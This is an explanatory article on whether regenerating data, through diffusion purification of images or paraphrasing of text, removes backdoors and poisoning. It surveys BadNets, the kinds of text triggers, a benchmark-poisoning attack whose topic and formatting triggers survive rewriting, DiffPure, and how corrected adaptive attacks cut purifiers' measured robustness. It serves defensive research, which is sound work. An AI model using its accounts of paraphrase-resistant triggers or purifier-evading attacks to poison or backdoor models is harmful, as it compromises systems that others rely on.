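# Can regenerating inputs or outputs neutralize backdoors and data poisoning?

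## Backdoors, data poisoning and the idea of rebuilding the data

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, which can be a patch of pixels, an odd word, a writing style or a whole topic. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means changing training data so that a model trained on it acquires a property the attacker wants.

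A defender can regenerate data by passing them through a generative model and using the rebuilt version instead of the original. With images, where this is usually called purification, it can mean adding noise and removing it again, or masking parts of the picture and filling them in. With text, it usually means paraphrasing. The defender hopes that the rebuilt data keep their content and lose whatever the attacker added. Many other defences try to find the trigger or the poisoned examples, but regeneration is meant to work without identifying them.

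### One road sign, several attacks

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard example of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They used a detector for US road signs and a dataset of 8,612 photographs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. To the training data they added copies of stop signs with a picture about the size of a Post-it note pasted at the bottom, and labelled those copies "speed limit". They trained a separate model for each of three pictures: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The models classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

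On clean photographs, the three backdoored models had average accuracies of 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a model without a backdoor. A customer who checked only the average would probably have accepted all three. But for the model with the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was 76.3%, down from 88.3%. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

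The running example will be a slightly simpler version of this, a classifier that outputs "speed limit" for any sign with a small sticker on it.

A sticker can also fool a classifier that nobody has tampered with. An input slightly altered at test time to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. Gu and colleagues compare these inputs to bugs in a non-malicious model. To make one, an attacker has to compute a pattern that exploits weaknesses the network already has, whereas an attacker with a backdoor can pick any sticker, including one that looks innocent.

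Poisoning does not need a trigger. An attacker may want to make the classifier worse at everything, or to make it fail on one sign at one particular crossing. The attacker also does not need to change the labels. In a clean-label attack, a picture labelled "speed limit" really does show a speed-limit sign, but the attacker has altered some of its pixels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, gives a realistic case from malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared platform but antivirus software assigns the labels. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work.

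| Attack | When the attacker acts | What the attacker controls | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | At use | The input | A computed sticker fools an honest classifier |
| Poisoning without a trigger | Before training | Some training examples | The classifier gets worse overall, or fails on one chosen sign |
| Backdoor through poisoned data | Before training and again at use | Training examples and the input | Any sign with the chosen sticker becomes "speed limit" |
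| Backdoor through the model itself | Before delivery and again at use | The weights or training code, and the input | The same, possibly with spotless training data |

The last row is important for regeneration because whoever trains the model, or supplies the training code, can plant a backdoor without leaving anything in the customer's data to clean.

### Where the defender can rebuild

The earliest data a defender can regenerate is the training set, before training begins. One advantage, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), is that the defender can repair suspicious examples instead of discarding them. Such cleaning protects the model only during training. PureGen, for example, is applied before training and does not protect the model in use, according to *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025).

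Regenerating the training pictures doesn't change their labels. Even if the generative model perfectly rebuilds a stop sign without its sticker, the picture is still labeled "speed limit", so the classifier trains on a mislabeled example. This is better than a backdoor, because no sticker is left for the classifier to connect with the wrong label.

Regenerating the training data also doesn't remove a backdoor already in the model. Gu and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, though they were not studying regeneration. They retrained the final layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign model on clean photographs of Swedish signs, as a user who downloaded it without knowing about the backdoor might. The new model's accuracy on Swedish signs was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it. A model built the same way from a clean US model scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The Swedish training photographs were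 already clean, so purifying them could not have helped.

The next place to rebuild data is the input, just before it reaches the model. This is the natural choice for someone who uses a model through a cloud service and can't change its weights or training. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) is designed for this user, who sends in one image at a time and gets back a label. The backdoor stays in the weights, so every image has to go through the purifier for as long as the model is in service, and a sticker that survives the rebuilding still triggers the backdoor.

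The last thing that can be regenerated is the output, before anyone acts on it. This leaves the input and the weights unchanged, and the model has already produced the attacker's answer. It is useless for a road-sign classifier, because a reworded "speed limit" still means "speed limit". Regenerating outputs makes sense only when they can carry something besides their message, as a paragraph or a picture can. If those outputs later become training data for another model, as often happens with language models, paraphrasing them is again a way of regenerating a training set.

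### What the rebuilt version has to keep

Regeneration can remove the sticker because the sticker is unrelated to the sign. A generative model trained on ordinary pictures can fill in the bottom of a stop sign from the rest of it, most likely with red paint, so the defender doesn't need to know that the trigger was a yellow square.

In a face-recognition system, the trigger can be part of what a faithful reconstruction is supposed to preserve. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack that used physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings as triggers. A purifier can remove such a trigger only by changing what the photograph shows, for example by returning the face without its sunglasses.

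Text triggers differ in how likely they are to survive paraphrasing. In *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) sort them by level. The lowest is a changed character or a nonsense word, such as "cf" in front of a film review, followed by an inserted sentence, an unusual syntax, a style (one example puts a multiple-choice question into mock-Shakespearean English) and finally a topic. A competent paraphrase will remove "cf" and may modernise the Shakespearean English, but it has to keep the topic.

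*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) directly measures this difference. The attacker hides triggers in benchmark questions, expecting developers to use such questions to seed synthetic training data. Three language models rewrote the poisoned examples, and the results were measured with and without a subsequent filter for benchmark contamination. All rare-word triggers disappeared. Invisible zero-width characters survived in 0.80% of examples under one condition and in none under the others. When the trigger was the topic of AI, it survived in nearly every example, and models trained on the rewritten data gave the attacker's answer on 99.60% of triggered inputs, or 99.80% when the filter was also applied.

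In the same experiment, the attackers also used the parentheses around answer options as a trigger. These parentheses carry no meaning, yet the attack still had a 99.40% success rate after rewriting, probably because the rewriting models kept the answer format. An attacker can therefore hide a trigger in anything the rebuilding process preserves, whether that is meaning or formatting.

An attacker can also prepare for paraphrasing. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the trigger is a combination of subject, action, object and scene. The attacker writes several prompts that describe this combination in different words, converts each into the numerical representation that the image generator works from, and uses the whole set to plant the backdoor. A defender who rewords the prompt will probably still describe the same combination, which leaves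 the trigger in place.

There is a theoretical reason to expect regeneration to have trouble with backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data unless one assumes something about the attack. Regeneration relies, roughly, on the assumption that the attack sits in details the generative model will not reproduce. This is often true, but the attacker can design the attack so that it isn't.

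### How to tell whether it worked

Papers on backdoor defence most prominently report the attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker gets the intended behaviour. For the road-sign classifier, this is the share of stickered signs that it labels "speed limit". A defender wants a low rate, but a purifier can easily achieve one by ruining the picture. For example, painting every sign grey might well bring the rate close to zero.

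Two further measures guard against this. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs nobody has tampered with, and it shows how much the defence reduces accuracy in normal use. Accuracy on triggered inputs, scored against their true labels, shows whether the stickered stop sign is classified as a stop sign. Sun and colleagues report all three measures, and their results for simple blurring show why they are needed. Blurring is cruder than regeneration, but it can fail in the same way. The trigger in these tests was a single coloured pixel. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs.

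| Data and defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 93.7% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, weak blur | 92.0% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10, strong blur | 65.6% | 65.0% | 3.5% |
| GTSRB, no defence | 98.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| GTSRB, weak blur | 98.6% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| GTSRB, strong blur | 97.9% | 97.3% | 0.2% |

Strong blur on CIFAR-10 cuts attack success from 99.9% to 3.5%, but the classifier gets only 65% of the triggered images right. Nearly a third are assigned to a class that is neither the correct one nor the attacker's target, and accuracy on clean images is no higher. On the traffic signs, the same blur barely lowers accuracy, presumably because a road sign stays recognisable without its fine detail. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about another. Some detail on road signs does matter,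 though. Sun and colleagues found that purification with a diffusion model (a generative model that turns noise into data step by step) could erase the digits on traffic signs and leave the trigger in place.

When a model generates pictures instead of labels, there is no single right answer to count, so researchers use graded scores. *SemPurify* (2026) scores how much the attacker's target shows up in the generated result and how much of the intended content is preserved. Without a defence, the attack score was 0.86. SemPurify reduced it to 0.20, and an older method, DataElixir, reduced it to 0.21. On preserved content, SemPurify scored 0.78 and DataElixir 0.61. The developers were testing their own method, so the ranking deserves some caution, but these results show the same pattern as the blur figures, where two defences can reduce an attack about equally and still differ a lot in how much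 content they preserve.

### Attackers who know about the defence

All of these measures depend on which attacks the tester tries. Researchers classify attackers by their access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and see the answers. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

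The attacker's knowledge of the defence is a separate matter, and a more important one for regeneration. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) strictly defines it as one in which the attacker starts work after the defence is fully specified and is bound only by the stated limits on the attack. If the defenders then patch their method, the attacker has to start again against the patched version.

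*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) justifies assuming that the attacker knows so much by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input may count as a key. Many purifiers draw such numbers, and the attacker may then know how the noise is distributed but not the particular draw.

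They argue against testing only with existing attacks because people developed and tuned those attacks against older defences. When one fails against a new defence, the defence may be strong, or the attack may just be unsuited to it. Many attacks on images follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. A defence that scrambles the gradient will stop these attacks, but the inputs that fool the model still exist, and an attacker could find them by searching in another way. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be of "very limited utility".

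Averaging results across attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose two attacks each succeed on half of the images, but on different halves. The average suggests that the defence holds half the time, but a real attacker would use whichever attack works on each image and succeed every time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends scoring each image by the best attack against it.

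The warnings have had mixed success. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes hand-built attacks that got past thirteen published defences. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) examines defences against malicious instructions hidden in the text a language model processes, and still found several that their developers had never tested against an adaptive attack.

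Most of this advice was developed for adversarial examples, where the attacker can respond quickly to a new defence. A backdoor attacker has to choose a trigger before the model is trained, so a defender who later starts purifying inputs may catch that attacker unprepared. This advantage applies only to backdoors that already exist, because the next attacker can read about the purifier first and choose a trigger that it will preserve. A defence that removes yellow squares and nonsense words has therefore been shown to work only against easy triggers.

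## DiffPure: adding noise to an image and removing it again

Researchers first developed image purification to defend against adversarial examples and later applied it to triggers and poisoned images. Most image purifiers now follow DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). DiffPure adds random noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and gives the result to an ordinary classifier.

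### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Repairing pictures with a generative model predates DiffPure. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) trained PixelCNN, a model that predicts each colour value in a picture from the values before it. PixelCNN gave adversarial examples much lower probabilities than ordinary pictures, although people could barely see the difference. PixelDefend therefore replaces each value in turn with the most probable one within a small range of the original. Widening the range makes it more likely to remove the attack but also risks changing what the picture shows. On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend raised accuracy under the strongest attack tested from 32% to 70%.

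*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaces the whole input picture with one made by a GAN, whose generator turns a short list of random numbers into a picture. The method searches for the list that produces the picture closest to the input, and gives the classifier only that picture. The generator has learned from clean images, so it should be unable to reproduce the attacker's pattern. But it must still reproduce everything else, and the tests covered only handwritten digits and small grey pictures of clothes.

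Samangouei and colleagues considered it an advantage that the search makes gradient-based attacks difficult. Song and colleagues had also dismissed an attack through the whole of PixelDefend as too difficult, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes an attack that cut PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% while changing each colour value by at most about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

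### How DiffPure works

To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to clean pictures and teach a network to estimate how a noisy picture should change to become more probable. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise at time t = 1 and applies these estimates in small steps until t = 0. DiffPure starts from a noisy version of the input at an intermediate time t*.

The first stage mixes the input x with fresh random noise ε:

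x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

Each value of ε comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The number α depends on t* and on the noise schedule β, which sets how quickly the noise comes in:

α = exp(−∫ β(s) ds), with the integral running from 0 to t*

At t* = 0, α is 1 and the picture stays as it was. A larger t* fades the picture and strengthens the noise.

The second stage runs the diffusion model from t* back to 0. Each step moves the picture in the direction the network estimates and adds a little fresh noise. Nie and colleagues used steps of 0.001, so starting from t* = 0.1 takes 100 steps. The classifier then labels the result. DiffPure works without retraining the classifier or training the diffusion model on examples of attacks.

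Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure resembles *SDEdit* (2021), an image-editing method. According to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023), Blau and colleagues had a very similar idea at the same time, and others have since extended the approach to 3D data and audio.

### The original results

The main test used 512 pictures from CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the whole defence and could change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 levels. DiffPure had a clean accuracy of 89.02% and a robust accuracy (accuracy on the attacked pictures) of 70.64%. The best comparable classifier without extra training data used adversarial training, meaning it was trained on adversarial examples, and reached 87.50% and 65.24%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the limit was 4 levels and DiffPure's lead in robust accuracy was smaller, at 40.93% against 37.89%.

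DiffPure's lead over the adversarially trained classifiers was much larger on attacks that were not used in their training. One classifier, trained to resist small changes to colour values, had a robust accuracy of 49.0% against that kind of attack but only 4.8% against one that slightly bends the picture. DiffPure scored 70.0% against the first and 55.0% against the second.

An adaptive attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through every denoising step, and storing all the steps takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. DiffPure's accuracy was 70.64% under the adaptive attack and 89.58% under attacks computed against the classifier alone, so a test that ignored the defence would have overstated its robustness by about 19 points. Other researchers later corrected the attacks and found that even 70.64%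 was far too high.

### The argument for adding noise

Nie and colleagues treat clean and attacked pictures as two probability distributions and measure the difference between them with KL divergence, which is zero only when the distributions are identical. Their first theorem is that this divergence keeps falling as both sets of pictures go through the same noising process. At t = 1 both are almost pure noise, so hardly any difference remains. They conclude that at some t* the two distributions are close enough for the reverse process to recover a clean picture from either.

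However, the theorem shows only that the divergence falls as noise is added, not by how much. It would still hold if the divergence had barely fallen by t* = 0.1. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *ADBM* that the noised distributions often still differ noticeably, and that adding enough noise to fix this would ruin the image.

The second theorem limits how far the purified picture x̂ can be from the clean picture x:

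‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖εₐ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · Cₛ

Here εₐ is the attacker's change and γ is half the integral of β up to t*. C depends on the number of colour values and on how certain the limit has to be, and Cₛ depends on the largest output the network can give. The last two terms grow with t*, which explains why too much noise does harm. But the limit is lowest at t* = 0, where DiffPure does nothing and leaves the attack intact, so the theorem can't show that any amount of noise helps.

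For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, with images on a scale from −1 to 1 and 95% certainty, the first term is at most 3.5 and the second is about 27.5. Under the theorem, the purified image could therefore end up roughly nine times as far from the clean image as the attacked one was. The actual distance may well be much smaller, but it has to be measured in experiments.

### How much of the attack the noise hides

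DiffPure's CIFAR-10 model comes from *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), where β rises linearly from 0.1 to 20. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) gives the same values and adds that colour values run from −1 to 1. At t* = 0.1, the integral of β is 0.1 × 0.1 + ½ × 19.9 × 0.1² = 0.1095, so α is about 0.90. DiffPure therefore multiplies the image's colour values by about 0.95 (√α) and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32 (√(1 − α)).

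A change of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or 0.063, on this scale, because −1 to 1 is twice as wide as 0 to 1. Fading the picture reduces the change to 0.059. Even if the attacker uses the full allowance everywhere, each colour value shifts by only about 0.18 standard deviations of the noise, which is too little to detect from a single pixel.

But a CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Someone who had the clean picture and knew the attacker's pattern could combine the evidence from all of them. The shifts would add up in full, while the random noise would partly cancel and grow only by the square root of 3,072, which is about 55. The total shift would then be 0.18 × 55, or about 10, standard deviations of the total noise. This person could tell whether a noisy copy came from the clean or the attacked version with fewer than one error in a million.

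The same calculation for other noise levels gives these figures:

| t* | Strength of the picture | Standard deviation of the noise | Shift per colour value | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

*Both shifts are in standard deviations of the noise, for a change of 8/255 to every value.*

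Really hiding the attack on a CIFAR-10 picture would take a t* of about 0.5, which leaves little of the picture. Larger pictures can tolerate more noise, but they also give the attacker more values to change. Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.5 on face photographs, with attacks of up to 16/255. At 256 × 256 pixels with the same noise schedule, the total shift is still about 16.

A sticker is even easier to make out. Suppose one covers 4 × 4 pixels of a small road-sign picture and changes each colour value there by half the full range. At t* = 0.1, each change is 2.9 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the sticker remains visible after the noise is added. If DiffPure removes the sticker, it must do so during denoising.

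### What the denoiser does with the remaining information

Li and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe what an ideal reverse process would return. Given the noisy picture x(t*), the probability that it produces a particular picture z is proportional to

p(z) · exp(−‖x(t*) − √α · z‖² / (2(1 − α)))

The first factor, p(z), is how probable z is as a natural picture. The second is how well z accounts for the noisy picture.

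The clean picture and the attacked picture are two candidates for z. In the CIFAR-10 example, the second factor typically favours the attacked picture by more than 10²². The purifier returns the clean picture only if the model assigns it a probability that is higher by an even larger factor. Spread over the image's 3,072 values, a factor of 10²² is only about 1.7% per value. PixelCNN assigns low probabilities to adversarial examples, which suggests that many attacked pictures are improbable enough for the purifier to return the clean one. An attacker who knows about the purifier can look for a change that lowers the picture's probability less.

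A real diffusion model also has only a learned approximation of p(z), which can itself be attacked. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) argues that an attack that follows the gradient through the whole defence works mainly by steering the diffusion model towards pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

Experiments that change only the denoising and keep the noising the same suggest that the denoiser matters. Nie and colleagues tried a reverse process that adds no fresh noise. At the same t* of 0.1, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. Part of that gap is probably because the random version was harder to attack properly. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, made a similar comparison with a stronger attack and found a much smaller gap, 44.77% against 37.15%.

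Li and colleagues retrained the diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images into clean ones, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 42.2% to 47.7% with the same amount of noise.

*Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) reports experiments in which DiffPure was more robust without the noising stage, which suggests that the stage may not be needed. This fits the calculation above but deserves some caution, since results for purifiers depend heavily on the attack.

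### Choosing the noise level

Lee and Kim measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 by varying the number of noising steps from 30 to 300, which corresponds to t* from 0.03 to 0.3. Clean accuracy fell across this range, while robust accuracy rose until 200 steps and then fell. Between 100 and 200 steps, robust accuracy rose from 44.77% to 50.43% when the reverse process added fresh noise, and from 37.15% to 51.29% when it did not.

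Li and colleagues published figures for part of this range, using a reverse process without fresh noise:

| Noising steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.38% | 42.16% |
| 110 | 91.21% | 43.75% |
| 120 | 91.01% | 44.53% |
| 130 | 89.84% | 47.85% |
| 140 | 89.45% | 48.43% |
| 150 | 87.89% | 49.02% |

The extra 50 steps raise robust accuracy by about 7 points and lower clean accuracy by about 4.5 points. At Lee and Kim's peak of 200 steps, the total shift in the earlier calculation is still 4.8 standard deviations. So on CIFAR-10, the picture becomes too damaged to classify reliably before the noise hides the attack.

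A defender also has no principled way to pick t* in advance. Nie and colleagues used values at or near 0.1 on CIFAR-10, 0.15 on ImageNet and up to 0.5 on faces. Lee and Kim point out that proper validation of such settings is generally impossible, because the diffusion model trains without adversarial examples. A t* tuned against a known attack may be wrong for the next one. More noise also takes longer to remove, and Nie and colleagues already considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use. They add that it can't defend against colour changes, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

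Lee and Kim improved the trade-off in two ways. First, they purified the same picture several times with different random noise and combined the results. With 40 runs at 200 steps, clean accuracy rose by 8.17 points and robust accuracy stayed about the same, so some of the damage to the picture is random and averages out. Second, they purified the picture eight times in a row, with light noise at first and heavier noise later, and combined ten such runs. Robust accuracy was 55.82%, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure under the same attack, and clean accuracy was almost equal.

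Another approach, guidance, pulls the image back towards the input during denoising so that less content is lost. Lee and Kim tested it on a purifier called GDMP. Without guidance, clean accuracy was 87.70% and robust accuracy was 38.44%. One form of guidance raised clean accuracy to 89.96% but lowered robust accuracy to 24.06%. Another raised clean accuracy to 93.75% but lowered robust accuracy to 6.88%, presumably because staying close to the input also preserves the attack. Under an older attack that only approximates the gradient, robust accuracy had been between 74% and 76% for all three versions, so guidance had appeared to make almost no difference to robustness.

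## How purification's measured robustness fell when the attacks were corrected

DiffPure is the best documented case of a purifier that seemed more robust than it was because the attacks used to test it were faulty. Nie and colleagues measured its robustness on CIFAR-10 at 70.64% in 2022, and by 2025 other groups had published figures from 48% down to 3%. Some of that drop comes from repaired attacks. The rest comes from stricter ways of counting and a different limit on the attacker, so the figures aren't all directly comparable.

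### Gradient masking

Researchers speak of gradient masking when a defence stops gradient-based attacks without removing the pictures that fool the classifier.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, describes three ways a defence can mask its gradient. It can use an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It can use random numbers, so that the gradient changes from one run to the next. Or it can pass the picture through so many steps that the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back, because the effects of the steps multiply. If each of 100 steps shrank the gradient by a tenth, less than 0.003% of it would be left.

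Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, deals with a missing gradient. To compute a gradient, software runs the picture forwards through the purifier and the classifier, then works backwards from the error to the pixels. BPDA runs the real purifier forwards but puts a simpler function in its place on the way back. A purifier should return nearly the same picture it received, so the simplest choice is to act as if it had changed nothing. With g for the purifier and L for the classifier's error, this gives:

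gradient of L(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of L at g(x)

Each step of the attack is then slightly wrong, but many steps together can still find a picture that fools the classifier.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) accounts for a defence's randomness by running the defence several times on the same picture and averaging the gradients. This steers the attack towards a change that works against most random draws. An attack that uses a single draw may adapt to noise that the defence will never produce again.

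Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from one 2018 conference, all of whose developers claimed they could resist attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the six was PixelDefend, for which Song and colleagues had claimed 46% accuracy with an ordinary classifier. It added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier. Another defence randomly resized and padded its input. Its developers had called an attack that accounted for more of the random choices "computationally impossible", but EOT reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

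Only Defense-GAN partly withstood the corrected attacks. Athalye and colleagues found images that its generator can produce and that the classifier gets wrong. Defense-GAN would pass these images on unchanged if it always found the closest image its generator can make. But its search is imperfect and often alters them enough that the classifier no longer gets them wrong, and even a BPDA attack succeeded only 45% of the time. Some of the remaining robustness therefore came from the search not working as intended.

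### Repairing the attack on DiffPure

DiffPure is hard to attack because it adds random noise and then takes about 100 denoising steps. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also identifies randomness and the resources needed to compute full gradients as the main obstacles to testing purifiers of this kind. Nie and colleagues had used the adjoint method to save memory. Lee and Kim point out that this method is exact only in theory, because in practice it relies on a numerical solver that can introduce errors.

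They instead use a shortened version of the purifier, which removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. With 10 steps instead of 100, for example, the calculation can fit in memory, and software can compute the gradient directly. The attack uses the short version only to find its changes to the input. Lee and Kim combined these gradients with EOT, averaging over 20 random draws at each of 200 attack steps.

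| Defence | Earlier attack | Robust accuracy, earlier attack | Robust accuracy, direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18% | 0.00% |
| SODEF | Adjoint method | 57.76% | 49.28% |

*CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 of 255 levels per colour value. ADP is an older purifier similar to a diffusion model. DISCO and SODEF do not use diffusion.*

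The drop for SODEF is small, but it reverses the conclusion about whether SODEF helps. Without SODEF, the same classifier had a robust accuracy of 53.69%. The adjoint method made SODEF appear to raise this by 4 points, when SODEF actually lowered it by about 4 points.

BPDA had exposed weaknesses in the defences of 2018, but it made purifiers look stronger than they were. DiffPure scored 81.45% under it. BPDA probably overstated robustness because it leaves out how the purifier responds to the attacker's change, which matters much more for DiffPure than for a light clean-up of the picture. Many developers still treated BPDA as the strongest available test. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks for testing adversarially trained classifiers, was also too weak. Even with better gradients, it reduced DiffPure's score only to 63.60%.

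*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) solved the memory problem differently. It stores only the intermediate pictures and recomputes the denoising one step at a time as it works backwards to calculate the gradient, so memory use stays almost constant however many steps there are. A second objective pushes the partly denoised pictures away from the noisy pictures at the same stage. This gives the attack a signal at intermediate steps, so it depends less on the gradient passed back from the final label.

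DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.64% to 46.88%. On ImageNet, with pixel changes limited to 4 levels, it fell from 40.93% to 28.13%. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure beat the best comparable adversarially trained classifiers by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. With the new figures, DiffPure trailed them by about 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet.

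Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of gradient masking, one of which is that attacks without access to the model do better than attacks with full access. DiffPure did not show this sign. Kang and colleagues ran two attacks without model access, which left its accuracy at 83.37% and 82.81%, so the adjoint attack looked stronger even though it overstated DiffPure's robustness by more than 20 points. Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that their signs might not catch every case.

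### One purification or ten

DiffPure draws new noise on every run, so the same attacked picture may be classified as a ship on one run and a truck on the next. In most early tests, researchers purified each finished adversarial example once and recorded whether the label was right. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that this underestimates the risk whenever an attacker can try again. Someone attacking a login system, for instance, needs only one success.

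Suppose 3 out of 10 purifications of a picture lead to a wrong label. A single test then has a 70% chance of counting the picture as robust. The picture passes under majority vote, because seven labels are right, but fails under the worst-of-10 rule, because one error is enough. Athalye and colleagues had sometimes used the opposite extreme, in which an attack succeeds only if all ten labels are wrong. The measured robustness of the randomly resized defence fell to zero even under that rule.

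Wang and colleagues found that, for 46.3% of the pictures they tested with DiffPure, the attack worked on some purifications and failed on others. Robust accuracy was 42.54% averaged over ten purifications, but only 22.66% when a picture had to be classified correctly after all ten. They also proved that an unbiased estimate of the risk requires at least as many purifications as the attacker has tries.

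But worst of 10 lowers the score even when nobody attacks. On clean pictures, DiffPure's average accuracy was 90.98%, but its worst-of-10 accuracy was 76.56%, so about 14 points of the drop from 90.98% to 22.66% are not due to the attack. If every picture had the same 9% chance of an error on each run, only about 39% would be classified correctly in all ten runs, so the errors must be concentrated on a minority of difficult pictures.

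Wang and colleagues also think EOT can weaken an attack. If one change fools some purifications and a different change fools others, averaging the gradients across all of them may produce a change that fools neither group. DiffHammer therefore gives more weight to purifications that share a weakness. On DiffPure, this lowered average robust accuracy from 52.73% under the standard attack to 42.54%.

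Purification can also make an already robust classifier less robust. One adversarially trained classifier had a robust accuracy of 60.0% on its own. With DiffPure in front of it, average robust accuracy fell to 51.75% under the most effective attack, and the lowest worst-of-10 figure was about 35%. The classifier alone is deterministic, so repeating an attack would not have lowered its 60.0%.

### Faults in the attack code

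In DiffBreak, Kassis and colleagues checked the code behind the earlier attacks and found that even supposedly exact gradients were often wrong. They list five problems:

- **Too few random draws.** Earlier tests typically averaged 10 to 20, which leaves a lot of noise in the gradient. DiffBreak processes the draws in parallel and can use up to 128 on CIFAR-10.
- **Rounding of time.** A popular software library converts the starting time into another number format. If the attack recomputes the denoising steps without doing the same, it lands at slightly different times, and the differences add up. This probably affected several earlier tests.
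- **Randomness that doesn't repeat.** The backward calculation should reuse the random numbers from the forward run. For DiffPure this makes little difference, but it can matter for purifiers that use guidance.
- **Missing guidance gradients.** GDMP uses the original input to steer the denoising, so the attacker's change reaches the output by an extra route. Earlier code left that route out.
- **Mismatched steps.** DiffHammer's code calculated gradients for long denoising steps but applied them to pictures stored from short ones.

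Kassis and colleagues reran three attacks with repaired gradients, again under worst of 10.

| Attack | DiffPure, earlier code | DiffPure, repaired | GDMP, earlier code | GDMP, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient attack | 31.05% | 17.19% | 36.91% | 7.03% |
| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 37.70% | 3.91% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 27.54% | 7.81% |

*CIFAR-10, limit of 8 levels. The earlier figures come from Wang and colleagues' own table. Kassis and colleagues reprint the two for the standard attack the wrong way round.*

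The repairs lowered every figure, and GDMP's fell furthest, as one would expect if the missing guidance gradients had been protecting it.

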